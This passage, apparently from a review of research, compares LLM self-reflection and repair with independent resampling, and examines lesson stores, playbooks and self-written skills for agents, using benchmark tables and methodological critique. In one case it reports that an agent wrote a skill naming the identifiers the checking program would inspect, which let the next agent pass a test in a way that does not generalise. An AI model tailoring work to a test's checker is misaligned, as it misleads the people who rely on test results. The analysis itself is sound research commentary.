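|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 | 71.3 | 76.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 | 43.3 | 52.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 | 83.3 | 88.6 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 | 60.7 | 64.9 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 | 87.3 | 92.9 |
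| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 73.5 |

At 7B, Self-Refine scored 3.6 and 6.3 points below sampling, and forced Reflexion scored 5.5 and 10.1 points below it. All four differences are statistically significant. Self-Refine had exactly the same accuracy as a single answer in five of the six settings, so it trailed sampling mainly because three rounds of criticism didn't raise accuracy, while extra votes did.

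Forced Reflexion scored below a single answer in five settings. Its prompt may be partly responsible, because it included the sentence "Your answer may be wrong" even when the answer was right. Liu and colleagues had found that a similar hint makes models abandon correct answers.

A limit of 1,024 tokens per reply also exaggerates some of the losses. The limit sometimes cut off long MATH-500 solutions before the final answer. A method that relies on a single solution then has no answer to give, while a vote loses only one of its answers. On the 109 questions where every method of the 7B model produced a readable answer, Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant. These questions were also easier, so neither figure is clearly right.

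Mirzaei also ran Reflexion in its published form, where the model reflects only if it marks its answer wrong. The 1.5B model marked all 300 of its answers correct, although more than a quarter were wrong on GSM8K and more than half on MATH-500. It therefore never retried, and the experiment measured only a single answer plus a short verdict. On GSM8K this scored 74.0%, 3.9 points above sampling with the same very small amount of computation. Ordinary single answers scored 72.0% with almost the same amount, so the apparent advantage is probably noise. Without a count of the retries, the result could have been mistaken for evidence that reflection helps.

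The 3B model retried on 23% of GSM8K questions and 69% of MATH-500 questions. It scored about 1.5 points below sampling on both, which is well within the margin of error. The published version was not run at 7B, so the large losses at that size apply only to Self-Refine and to reflection forced on every answer.

### Judging answers and counting them

Mirzaei also tested the model's judgment separately. The model wrote eight solutions and picked the one it considered most likely to be correct. Mirzaei then compared this pick with the most common answer among the eight. Both results come from the same attempts, so only the final choice can explain a difference.

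| Model and benchmark | Model picks (%) | Most common answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3 | 79.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7 | 58.0 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0 | 89.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0 | 69.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7 | 92.7 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3 | 72.7 |

With the two smaller models, taking the most common answer was 5 to 17 points more accurate than letting the model pick. The 1.5B model picked the first solution in the list about three-quarters of the time. At 7B the difference was small enough to be luck, mainly because the model agreed with the majority more often. It disagreed with the majority on 32 of 300 questions, compared with 85 for the 1.5B model. When the 7B model disagreed and one of the two answers was right, the model's answer was the right one in only 20% of cases on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500. These percentages are based on very few questions, so a larger model could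 well do better.

A model that can't tell its good solutions from its bad ones has little basis for deciding what to revise, even though picking a solution from a list is a different task from diagnosing a mistake.

*Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) offers another reason for the losses. When reading and writing share a fixed window of tokens, a revision has less room for reasoning than a fresh attempt because the previous draft must also fit in the window. With a 2,000-token window, 200 tokens of question and instructions, and a 600-token draft, a fresh attempt has 1,800 tokens for reasoning and a revision has 1,200. The revision also yields only one answer, so it can't benefit from voting among several.

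Voting has limits too, because attempts by the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, *n* attempts are equivalent to only *n* / (1 + ρ(*n* − 1)) independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, ten attempts are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above about 3.3. Reflection could beat voting if it led the model to an approach it would rarely try otherwise. The computation spent on reading also matters less when the context window is large. Nguyen and colleagues mainly tested debate, which self-consistency matched or beat in 93% of 980 settings, but the gap nearly disappeared with large windows.

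### Repairing a program or writing a new one

Programs usually come with tests, so a model repairing its code can find out whether an attempt worked, which Mirzaei's models could not. Tests also make voting unnecessary, because sampling can continue until a program passes. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repair with sampling new programs. In the repair procedure, the model writes some initial programs, sees an error message for each one that fails, explains the fault and writes a new version. The baseline samples as many new programs as the repair procedure writes in total, including repairs.

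Whether repairing programs beat writing new ones depended on how GPT-4's budget was split between first attempts and repairs. On 300 problems from APPS, a collection of programming challenges, ten first programs with one repair each had a success rate 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. Two first programs with ten repairs each had a success rate 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. Repair therefore worked better with more varied first attempts, presumably because they were more likely to include one close to a solution.

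Across all the ways of dividing the budget, GPT-4's best result was 8% above the baseline. GPT-3.5 gained little on APPS overall, but as much as 34% on the hardest problems. Both percentages are relative gains. The main analysis measures the budget in programs generated, so it doesn't count the computation spent writing explanations. Olausson and colleagues found the same general trends when they counted tokens instead.

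Better explanations made repair more effective. When a stronger model explained the faults, repair by the weaker model beat fresh sampling at every budget. Olausson and colleagues also asked 16 people to explain the faults in 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. The share of GPT-4's repairs that passed rose from 33.3% with its own explanations to 52.6% with the human ones, and from 3.7% to 14.7% on the hardest problems. GPT-4's explanations contained no expressions of doubt, yet 32 of 80 were obviously wrong, compared with 7 of 80 human ones. The experiment didn't count the time people spent, but it shows that GPT-4 could have repaired many more programs with better diagnoses.

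*Try Again, Don't Look Back* examines what happens when a small model rereads its failed program. Three Qwen2.5-Coder models had up to eight retries on each of 378 short Python problems. The table shows the percentage solved.

| What the retry prompt added to the task | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program and notice of failure | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
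| Failed program and test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| Failed program, test output and request for a diagnosis | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

Models that diagnosed their failures used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many tokens as those that started afresh, but only the 7B model solved more problems, and only slightly more. Showing the model its old program caused the weak results. When the prompt included that program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Writing a diagnosis reduced these repeats by about a third. A diagnosis without the failed program might therefore have done better, but the experiment didn't test this.

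Seeing the old program did less harm to models with better first attempts, in two model families. This suggests that larger models should do better at repair, and Arimbur (2026) found that they did in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*. On HumanEval, each model either repaired its program up to four times or wrote five independent programs.

| Model | Repair: solved (%) | Repair: tokens | Sampling: solved (%) | Sampling: tokens |
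|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8 | 195,000 | 79.9 | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3 | 112,000 | 90.9 | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6 | 155,000 | 86.0 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7 | 102,000 | 92.7 | 223,000 |

The three larger models solved at least as many problems by repairing their programs as by sampling five, and Arimbur concludes that repair also uses fewer tokens. But repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while the token count for sampling includes all five programs even if the first one passed. For the 70B model, each sampled program used about 280 tokens, and the first attempt in the repair runs solved 83% of the problems. If sampling's first program had done as well and sampling had also stopped at the first success, it would have used fewer than 80,000 tokens, compared with 112,000 for repair. The claimed token savings for this model therefore come from the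 stopping rule.

The accuracy results are more favorable to repair, although with the 70B model it leads by only four problems. The two conditions also used different temperatures, as Arimbur acknowledges. The model sampled words randomly when writing fresh programs but always chose the most probable word when repairing.

In that comparison, the models repaired their code using only the error message and were not asked to reflect. In a separate test with up to two repairs, the 70B model gained 6.7 points with the error message alone, 11.0 when it first explained the bug and 12.2 when it reasoned through the cause step by step. Qwen3 gained 3.7, 6.1 and 7.3 points. The ordinary prompt told the models to return only code, so the larger gains may come from the chance to reason in words. Scores before any repair also varied by up to three points between runs. But the prompts ranked in the same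 order for all three models that were tested with every prompt, so writing an explanation probably helped. Arimbur did not compare these longer prompts with sampling at the same cost.

### Agents that search and use tools

For an agent, another attempt may mean repeating a whole series of searches or commands. *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) measured accuracy and total tokens, including those the model reads, for several agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents answered HotpotQA questions, solved GSM8K problems with a calculator, and checked claims from the FEVER benchmark against Wikipedia. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct answers and the average tokens per task.

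| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 38.3 (9,162) | 62.2 (3,508) | 75.7 (3,720) |
| One attempt, then a review of the answer | 39.2 (12,399) | 63.7 (5,996) | 85.9 (4,752) |
| Vote among three attempts | 44.4 (27,846) | 63.3 (10,752) | 79.2 (11,434) |
| Model combines three attempts | 42.8 (35,398) | 66.7 (15,037) | 87.7 (13,945) |
| Reflexion | 46.0 (46,567) | 78.4 (18,715) | 84.7 (5,676) |

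Reflexion scored highest on HotpotQA and FEVER, but Simhadri gave it up to seven trials and used oracle stopping, which ends the trials once an answer matches the answer key. FEVER has only three labels (supported, refuted and not enough information), so a program that tried each label once would score 100% under the same rule. Three independent attempts would also have scored higher if the answer key had picked the best one. Simhadri warns that the accuracy and token counts for Reflexion are both too optimistic. Even with this advantage, Reflexion beat voting on HotpotQA by only 1.6 points, and it used 67% more tokens.

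The review is a fairer test because it did not use the answer key. The model reread its trajectory and could rewrite the answer, but it could not search again. The review hardly helped on HotpotQA or FEVER. The clearest case here of self-review beating sampling is GSM8K, where the review raised accuracy by 10.2 points with 28% more tokens and beat a vote among three attempts while using less than half as many tokens.

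The first attempts were surprisingly poor, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 75.7% as an agent on GSM8K, while the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B scored about 90% in Mirzaei's experiments by writing out a solution. The agent's format probably caused some of the errors, and a second pass outside that format may have fixed them without identifying their cause.

Li and Tao tested Claude models on database questions, questions about a large network of facts, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, where an agent completes software tasks by typing commands. Each agent made five attempts at each task without learning whether any had succeeded. A task counted as solved if any of them succeeded.

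| Benchmark | Tasks | Independent attempts (%) | With reflections (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL (databases) | 51 | 49.0 | 58.8 |
| WikiTQ (databases) | 49 | 40.8 | 49.0 |
| KGQA (network of facts) | 69 | 31.9 | 33.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 23.6 | 25.8 |

All four differences favor reflection, but none is statistically significant. On Terminal-Bench, the reflecting agent solved two more tasks. The comparison also gives both sides the same number of attempts, so the reflecting agent had extra tokens. On every benchmark except KGQA, the agent was Claude Haiku 3.5 and the reflections came from the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Those gains may therefore come from a better model's advice, as in the experiments by Olausson and colleagues. On KGQA, where Sonnet wrote its own reflections, it answered one more question correctly with reflection.

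Reflection did better when Li and Tao combined it with a tree search, which returns to earlier points in an attempt and tries different actions from there. With reflections, the search's success rate rose from 23.2% to 34.8% on KGQA and from 49.0% to 60.8% on WikiSQL. Both gains are significant at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.039 and 0.031), but neither would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

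### When an attempt costs more than tokens

Tree search needs an environment that the program can return to an earlier state. This is easy with a database that the agent only reads, but Li and Tao could not do it on Terminal-Bench, where each command may change the files. Yu, Yao and colleagues note in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) that advice in the prompt can't undo a change the agent has already made. Their method restores an earlier state of the environment and keeps notes from the abandoned attempt. It raised average success rates by up to 6.6 points over other methods, but this gain includes the benefit of restoring the state.

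Independent attempts have the same problem. An agent that has sent an email or deleted a customer's data can't make four more attempts and take a vote. Even if the environment can be reset, two long trajectories rarely match step for step, so there may be no majority. Mirzaei makes a related point about open-ended writing, where the practical alternative to criticism is picking one draft, and criticism may well work better.

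The cost of the attempt itself then matters more than the cost of the reflection. Suppose each attempt costs *C*, including any money or time spent outside the model, and reflecting adds *r*. If a plain retry succeeds with probability *p* and a retry with a reflection succeeds with probability *p′*, the expected costs per success are *C*/*p* and (*C* + *r*)/*p′*. Reflection is cheaper when

*p′*/*p* > 1 + *r*/*C*.

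If an agent spends 2,000 tokens on an attempt and 1,000 on a reflection, reflecting has to raise the success rate by half, say from 30% to 45%, to do as well as spending the same tokens on more attempts. If each attempt also uses laboratory time worth 50,000 tokens, a rise from 30% to 30.6% is enough. This assumes that the success rates stay the same from one attempt to the next, which is optimistic for hard tasks.

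The WebShop results of Bai and colleagues show how much the comparison can depend on whether the budget is measured in tokens or attempts. GPT-5.4 nano recovered more failed shopping requests with reflections than with plain retries, but its token use rose by an even larger factor. Reflection therefore used more tokens per recovered request, and an agent retrying without notes could have made many more attempts with the same number of tokens. In a real store, each failed attempt could mean paying for and returning the wrong product, so reflection would probably be cheaper.

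## Do lessons from one task help on a different task?

Reflection would take much less compute per task if one note could help on many later tasks. If an agent writes a 1,000-token lesson and uses it on a hundred tasks, the writing averages ten tokens per task, though the agent also has to reread the lesson each time. To be useful across different tasks, the note has to contain something more general than a detail of one task, such as the location of the scissors.

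### How a lesson store works

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, describe a simple lesson store for a frozen model:

1. **Extract.** After a task, the model reads the trajectory and writes several lessons. Successes yield strategies that worked, and failures yield pitfalls to avoid.
2. **Store.** The program saves each lesson with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself.
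3. **Retrieve.** When a new task arrives, the program looks for lessons from similar tasks. It compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar meanings.
4. **Insert.** The program adds the closest matches to the instructions that the agent reads before acting.
5. **Update.** After the new task, the program adds the new lessons to the old ones.

A good lesson can still fail to help if, for example, the program never retrieves it or the agent applies it to a situation it doesn't fit.

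Other designs differ mainly in what they extract and how they update the store. ExpeL, an early design from 2024, draws its lessons from many past episodes, according to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026). *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) notes that ExpeL's extraction prompt has rules for leaving out task-specific details. Reflexion's prompt has no such rules and hardly needs them, since its notes only have to help with the same task.

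Dynamic Cheatsheet, from 2025, keeps a single document of strategies and code snippets. In its cumulative mode, the model rewrites this document as new tasks come in, using its own outputs and no answer key. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, found that a full rewrite can discard useful material. They ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a benchmark where agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email. At one point the document had 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut it to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent reached with no document.

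The paper's method, ACE, avoids full rewrites by keeping a "playbook" of separate bullet points. The model attempts the task under one prompt, draws lessons from the attempt under a second, and turns those lessons into small additions or corrections under a third. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook and removes near-duplicates. Each bullet point also has counters for how often the agent marked it as helpful or harmful.

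### ReasoningBank and the model's own verdict

Ouyang and colleagues tested ReasoningBank on WebArena, a set of simulated websites that includes a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. The tasks arrived one at a time, and the memory store started empty. A language model read each trajectory and judged whether the agent had succeeded, and the agent never learned the true outcome. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, including with two other kinds of memory. Synapse stores trajectories of successful attempts, and AWM stores routines extracted from such trajectories.

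| Model | No memory | Synapse | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

ReasoningBank also raised the share of software issues that the two Gemini models resolved on SWE-Bench-Verified, from 34.2% to 38.8% for one and from 54.0% to 57.4% for the other.

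Further tests on the shopping tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash address two of the alternative explanations for such gains. One is that the agent benefits just from having old observations in its prompt. When Synapse stored failed trajectories as well as successful ones, it solved 41.7% of the tasks, while ReasoningBank solved 49.7%, so rewriting trajectories as lessons clearly worked better than pasting them in. The other explanation is that the gains come from extra computation. An agent without memory that made five attempts at each task and picked the best solved only 42.2%.

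Most of the benefit, however, came from lessons drawn from successes. With no memory, the agent solved 39.0% of the shopping tasks. Lessons from successes alone raised this to 46.5%, and adding lessons from failures raised it another 3.2 points, or about six tasks.

The system depends on a judge's verdicts, and the judge was right about 72.7% of the shopping trajectories. A perfect judge did best, but the results hardly changed when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%. This may be partly because a trajectory can contain sound advice about a website even if the judge is wrong about how the attempt ended.

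The evidence is weaker for tasks that have less in common. Two tasks in the same online shop share its menus and search function, so a lesson from one can apply almost directly to the other. Some WebArena tasks span several sites, and on these Ouyang and colleagues report that ReasoningBank beat the strongest rival method by an average of 4.6 points. But judging by the scores, there appear to be only 29 such tasks, and ReasoningBank solved one or two more of them than the agent without memory, depending on the model.

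Mind2Web, a benchmark of recorded web tasks, includes a test on types of website that the agent has not seen before. On this test, the lessons raised the share of steps that Gemini 2.5 Flash got right from 31.9% to 36.6%, but the share of whole tasks it completed rose only from 1.0% to 1.6%.

### ACE with and without reliable feedback

Zhang and colleagues used one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, for all three of ACE's roles, so no stronger model could pass its knowledge to a weaker one. In the offline test, the agent built its playbook on training tasks and then attempted different test tasks. In the online test, it attempted each test task once and then updated the playbook.

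On AppWorld, the agent averaged 42.4% across the benchmark's four scores without a playbook. A playbook built offline raised the average to 59.4% when the reflecting model was given the correct solutions, and to 57.2% when it was not. Even without the solutions, the model had useful feedback because AppWorld runs the agent's code and shows whether it worked. Putting solved training examples in the prompt instead of a playbook gave 46.0%.

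In the online setting, ACE scored 59.5% and Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 51.9%, but the ACE agent had first built a playbook on the training tasks. When it started without that playbook, it scored 56.1%, which reduces its lead from 7.6 points to 4.2.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. An offline version that saw each training task only once scored 56.8%. Removing the separate reflection step as well lowered the score to 55.1%, so that step accounts for only 1.7 of the 17 points gained. The reduced version still wrote lessons from its trajectories, so this result is little evidence about the value of lessons in general. It does suggest that an extra round of reflection matters less than a detailed playbook.

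Two financial benchmarks show the effect of worse feedback. In FiNER, the model labels parts of financial reports with one of 139 categories. In Formula, it applies financial concepts and calculates an answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Correct answers available for learning | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | – | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| ACE, offline | Yes | 78.3 | 85.5 |
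| ACE, offline | No | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| ACE, online | Yes | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| ACE, online | No | 67.3 | 78.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, online | Yes | 74.2 | 69.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, online | No | 68.3 | 62.5 |

Without correct answers, ACE gained almost nothing on FiNER offline and lost 3.4 points online. Dynamic Cheatsheet lost accuracy on both benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that misleading signals can pollute the playbook when there is no answer key or code output to correct them. *Always-On Agents* calls this danger a self-confirmation trap, in which an agent that judges its own work stores lessons that are consistent with each other but wrong.

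Formula is an exception, because ACE gained 11 points or more there without being given any correct answers. A model can check a calculation by redoing it, but it has no similar way to check which of 139 labels an accountant would choose. If that explains the exception, it fits the results for intrinsic self-correction, which also worked best where answers were easy to verify.

A playbook can also fail by growing too long. In *RIZZ*, Goel, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026) ran ACE with Claude Haiku 4.5 on streams of varied tasks. On StreamBench, the playbook grew beyond 130,000 tokens and the average score fell from 60.1% to 17.2%. On TRACE, it overflowed the model's 200,000-token window and the score fell from 63.7% to 4.7%. These collapses are better evidence about managing a playbook's length than about the quality of its lessons. Goel and colleagues were testing ACE as a rival to their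 own method, and ACE can prune its playbook when the window fills up, so a different configuration might have prevented the collapses.

On a benchmark of customer-service conversations, where the playbook didn't cause this problem, ACE raised the success rate only from 35.2% to 37.0%. Goel and colleagues' method reached 40.0%. It groups lessons by kind of task and automatically checks each answer to decide what to store.

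### Lessons from whole tasks and from parts of tasks

Feng and colleagues obtained a less favorable result for lesson stores. They tested eleven models on the same AppWorld benchmark, as well as on office work and data analysis. One agent handled each task as a whole and then wrote one note about it. A second agent split each task into subtasks and wrote one note about each subtask. The notes were either Python functions or text listing a procedure and its pitfalls. Before each task or subtask, the program retrieved the five closest notes. The table shows average success in percent.

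| Notes in the store | Notes on whole tasks | Notes on subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1 | 24.8 |
| Text | 20.9 | 26.7 |
| Code | 18.0 | 25.3 |

Text notes about whole tasks lowered the average score on all three benchmarks, and text notes about subtasks raised it on all three. The average effects are small, with overlapping 95% intervals, but some models' scores changed a lot. On AppWorld, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 68.1% to 58.0% with whole-task notes and rose from 68.3% to 72.4% with subtask notes. But Qwen3-235B improved with whole-task notes, from 7.4% to 18.0% on AppWorld.

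The agents also differed, since one of them planned its subtasks in advance. To check whether this mattered, Feng and colleagues gave the subtask notes to the agent that worked on whole tasks. That agent did better with the subtask notes than with its own on every benchmark, so at least part of the effect comes from the notes.

This may explain why ACE did so well on AppWorld, where whole-task notes did harm. ACE and ReasoningBank draw several small lessons from one trajectory, whereas Feng and colleagues' whole-task agent had to put everything into a single lesson. A note about logging in to the email app applies to many more tasks than a note about paying a restaurant bill and then emailing the receipt.

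Feng and colleagues propose a score for how useful a note is likely to be. It needs only the notes and the task descriptions. Let *c*₁ to *c*ₙ be the similarities between a note's embedding and the embeddings of *N* tasks. The score multiplies two quantities:

- Specificity is the probability that the note is at least as similar to its closest task as two randomly chosen tasks are to each other.
- Abstractness is exp(*H*)/*N*, where *H* is the entropy of the similarities after the program converts them into a probability distribution. It equals 1 if the note is equally similar to every task, and approaches 1/*N* if the note resembles only one.

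A note needs to be somewhat specific and somewhat abstract to score well. "Begin with the desk in the study" is specific but not abstract, while "be careful" may be about equally far from every task.

The subtask agent succeeded on 22.8% of tasks when it retrieved the lowest-scoring notes and on 31.0% when it retrieved the highest-scoring ones. Typical tasks could account for this gap if they are easier and also tend to be matched with higher-scoring notes. Feng and colleagues therefore split a store of notes into two halves by score and ran the same tasks with each half. The agent did better with the higher-scoring half, which is stronger evidence that the notes affected the success rate.

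### The same episode before and after repair

Zhang and Lin (2026), in *After the Fix*, tested whether the record of an agent's work on a failed task makes a better memory once the agent has fixed its solution. They saved the record when the agent first failed. The agent then received feedback and tried again, for up to ten rounds, until its solution was accepted, and they saved the record again. They gave each version to an agent working on a different, related task, and had another agent do that task with no memory.

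The experiment had three settings, each with 100 pairs of tasks. One used ThinkingBox, which simulates office procedures in insurance and consulting. The other two used the same 100 pairs from APEX, which consists of professional tasks in banking, law and consulting. In one APEX setting, the second agent inherited the files from the first task, and in the other it received only text. Zhang and Lin tested eleven conditions per setting, for a total of 3,300 runs, all with fast DeepSeek models. The table shows how many of the 100 second tasks were successful, before and after the repair where both results exist.

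| What the second agent received | ThinkingBox | APEX with files | APEX with text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42 | 44 | 47 |
| Final state of the first task only | 37 → 36 | 45 → 44 | 45 → 47 |
| Full history | 23 → 67 | 42 → 41 | 45 → 45 |
| Abstract procedures and rules | 35 → 64 | 39 → 42 | 44 → 45 |
| Mixture of summary or rules with details | 28 → 60 | 41 → 45 | 48 → 40 |
| Summary of the accepted solution | 56 | 40 | 40 |
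| The same summary plus the actions taken | 67 | 44 | 52 |

In ThinkingBox, the number of successes was 42 with no memory, 23 with the full history of a failure, and 67 with the repaired history. The repaired history led to 44 more successes than the full history, but only 25 more than no memory.

Repairing the history turned 46 failures into successes and two successes into failures. In 22 of the 46 cases, the agent had also succeeded without any memory, so the repair only removed the harm caused by the failed history. In the other 24, the agent had failed both without memory and with the failed history, so the repaired history helped it succeed where an empty memory had not. Zhang and Lin ran each condition only once per task, so some of these changes are probably luck.

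The larger gain from repairing the full history is weak evidence for storing full histories rather than abstract rules. Repair helped the full history by 15 points more than it helped the rules, but 12 of those points come from how harmful the unrepaired history was. After repair, the two formats differed by only three tasks.

The lessons helped the second agent only when they included the fix. The rules written before repair most closely match an ordinary reflection, where the agent knows that it failed but hasn't found a solution. With these rules, the second agent succeeded on 35 tasks, about as many as with a bare description of the first task's final state and somewhat fewer than when it was given nothing.

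Much of the content of the repaired memories was a single office convention. ThinkingBox requires the agent to open a ticket, do the work and then close it. After repair, violations of this rule fell from 55 to 2 with the full history and from 40 to 7 with abstract rules. In one pair, the second customer's eligibility differed from the first customer's, so copying the earlier decision would have been wrong. The agent without memory made the right decision but created a ticket already marked as solved. With the repaired rules, it made the same decision and handled the ticket correctly.

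A simulated user with private access to the differences between the agent's result and what the checking program expected gave the feedback that led to this lesson. The repaired record therefore contained outside information about the rules. This fits the earlier finding that feedback helps most when its writer knows something the model does not. An agent reflecting alone might never have discovered the ticket rule. The gains are also less certain than 100 pairs would suggest, because the pairs fall into only 15 families of similar tasks and the statistical evidence weakens when the analysis accounts for this.

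On APEX, Zhang and Lin did not establish a benefit from repair in either version. The averages stayed the same even though many individual results changed. With text only, the total number of successes using the full history was 45 both before and after repair, but ten tasks went from failure to success and ten from success to failure.

In one of the losses, the first user's approval made a choice that suited one request look like a general rule. The second task was a company valuation, and the request explicitly called for mid-year discounting, which treats money as arriving halfway through each year, so the final value should have been discounted over 5.5 years. The stored rules from the first task described discounting over the full final year as approved by the user, which here meant six years. The agent calculated both versions, chose the six-year one, and got 40.45 and 44.83 instead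 of 41.62 and 46.22. The agent without memory and every agent with an unrepaired record passed this task, while every agent with one of the three repaired formats received no credit.

In another APEX pair, repair had the opposite effect. With an unrepaired record, the agent combined 4,900 rows of product data, although the request specified a 2,500-row table. With the repaired record, it used the right table, as did the agent without memory.

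Zhang and Lin also compared a summary of the accepted solution with the same summary plus the actions the agent had taken. Adding the actions raised the number of successes from 56 to 67 in ThinkingBox and from 40 to 52 in APEX with text only. In two ThinkingBox cases, the summary already included the instruction to set a ticket's type to "task", but the agent followed it only when it could also see the actions. This is another example of the knowing-doing gap, and it suggests that a worked example can help even if it adds no new rule. However, only the APEX difference remained significant after the main statistical correction, and it did not remain so after a stricter one. The 52 successes were only five more than with no memory, a difference that could be due to chance.

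### Repeated campaigns in materials discovery

In *MADE* (2026), a set of simulated environments for materials research, an agent tries to find new stable compounds within a limited number of queries. It proposes structures one at a time and learns the formation energy of each. *Does Verbal Self-Reflection Transfer to Long-Horizon Scientific Discovery?* (Tan, Tsang and Qian) tested two Qwen models on 30 chemical systems, with eight episodes per system. The agents reflected after each episode and used their notes in the next. Reflection led the smaller model to find 4.6 more new stable materials per episode and the larger one to find 6.5 more.

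The yield also rose from one episode to the next. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that the gains come from the agent's memory and not from randomness. The inference is reasonable, since yields might vary a lot across independent episodes but would not be expected to rise steadily.

A rising yield doesn't show which part of the memory helped, though. The agent returned to the same chemical system, so the test is closer to retrying a task than to transferring a lesson to a different one. A plain list of the compounds already tried, with their energies, could produce the same upward trend. The list would help even more if an agent could earn credit for proposing the same compound again in a later episode. The extra tokens used for reflection could also have contributed to the trend.

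The notes led the agents to concentrate their queries on families of compounds that had come close to stability and to cover fewer compositions overall. This helped in these 30 systems, but Tan and colleagues warn that it could make an agent settle too early where stable compounds are sparse, a case they did not test. They also found that agents sometimes failed to follow their own notes.

### Skills and instruction files that models write for themselves

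Commercial agents now read "skills", which are folders of instructions, scripts and reference material for a kind of task. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether skills help on 87 tasks from fields such as science, finance and cybersecurity. Skills based on human expertise raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and agent software. Three of these agents also tried the tasks with skills they had written themselves.

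| Agent | No skills (%) | Self-written skills (%) | Expert skills (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

All three did worse with their own skills than with none. The agent wrote the skills before anyone had attempted the task. It read the task, was told not to solve it, and wrote advice for a fresh agent. This therefore doesn't test reflection on failure, but it does show that a model's advice can be worthless or harmful when it isn't based on experience.

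The reasons for the drop are only partly clear. Li and colleagues examined a small number of runs with unusually large differences. In ten of twelve runs with Codex or Gemini CLI, the second agent never opened the skills, so their content can't have caused the failures in those runs. With Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes used up time that the agent needed for the task.

Skills that the agent did read could lead it to a wrong answer. In one task, the agent had to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. The self-written skill stated as fact that the measurements were in millimeters, and the second agent applied the conversion without questioning it, which made its answer wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The benchmark later began accepting the millimeter reading as well, so the example is less clear-cut.

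The greatest success also came from task-specific details rather than general advice. In a task about fixing a web page that shifted while loading, the agent wrote its skill inside the environment where the test would take place. The skill named the faulty components and the identifiers the checking program would inspect. The next agent passed every time, but the skill would be useless on any other page.

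*SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, reports milder earlier results from the same benchmark, with an average loss of 1.3 points from self-written skills across seven configurations. Retrieval can lower performance even when the advice is good. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that performance on SkillsBench tasks dropped substantially when agents had to choose which of the expert skills to load, and when other skills were mixed in.

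Many software projects now also include an instruction file for coding agents, often named AGENTS.md. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents with and without a file that a model had written after reading the project's code. Like the self-written skills, these files did not draw on past attempts. With the files, the share of issues resolved was 0.5 percentage points lower on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 2 points lower on 138 tasks from less popular ones. Neither difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.87 and 0.37), but the cost per task rose by 20% and 23%.

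The agents mostly followed the instructions in the files, so they explored and tested more, but they didn't solve more issues. Files written by the projects' own developers did significantly better than the model-written ones (*p* = 0.038), although their 2.4-point gain over having no file could still be due to chance (*p* = 0.21).

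## Does it matter what the reflection says?

An agent may succeed more often with stored lessons even if it doesn't follow their advice. Placebo reflections can help show whether the advice itself made the difference.

### Emptied, corrupted and replaced lessons

Zhao and colleagues ran a large test of this kind with 13 models and nine environments. It covered four systems that store experience for frozen models: ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank, and G-Memory, which serves a team of agents. All four put lessons into the prompt, and all except ReasoningBank also add records of past attempts.

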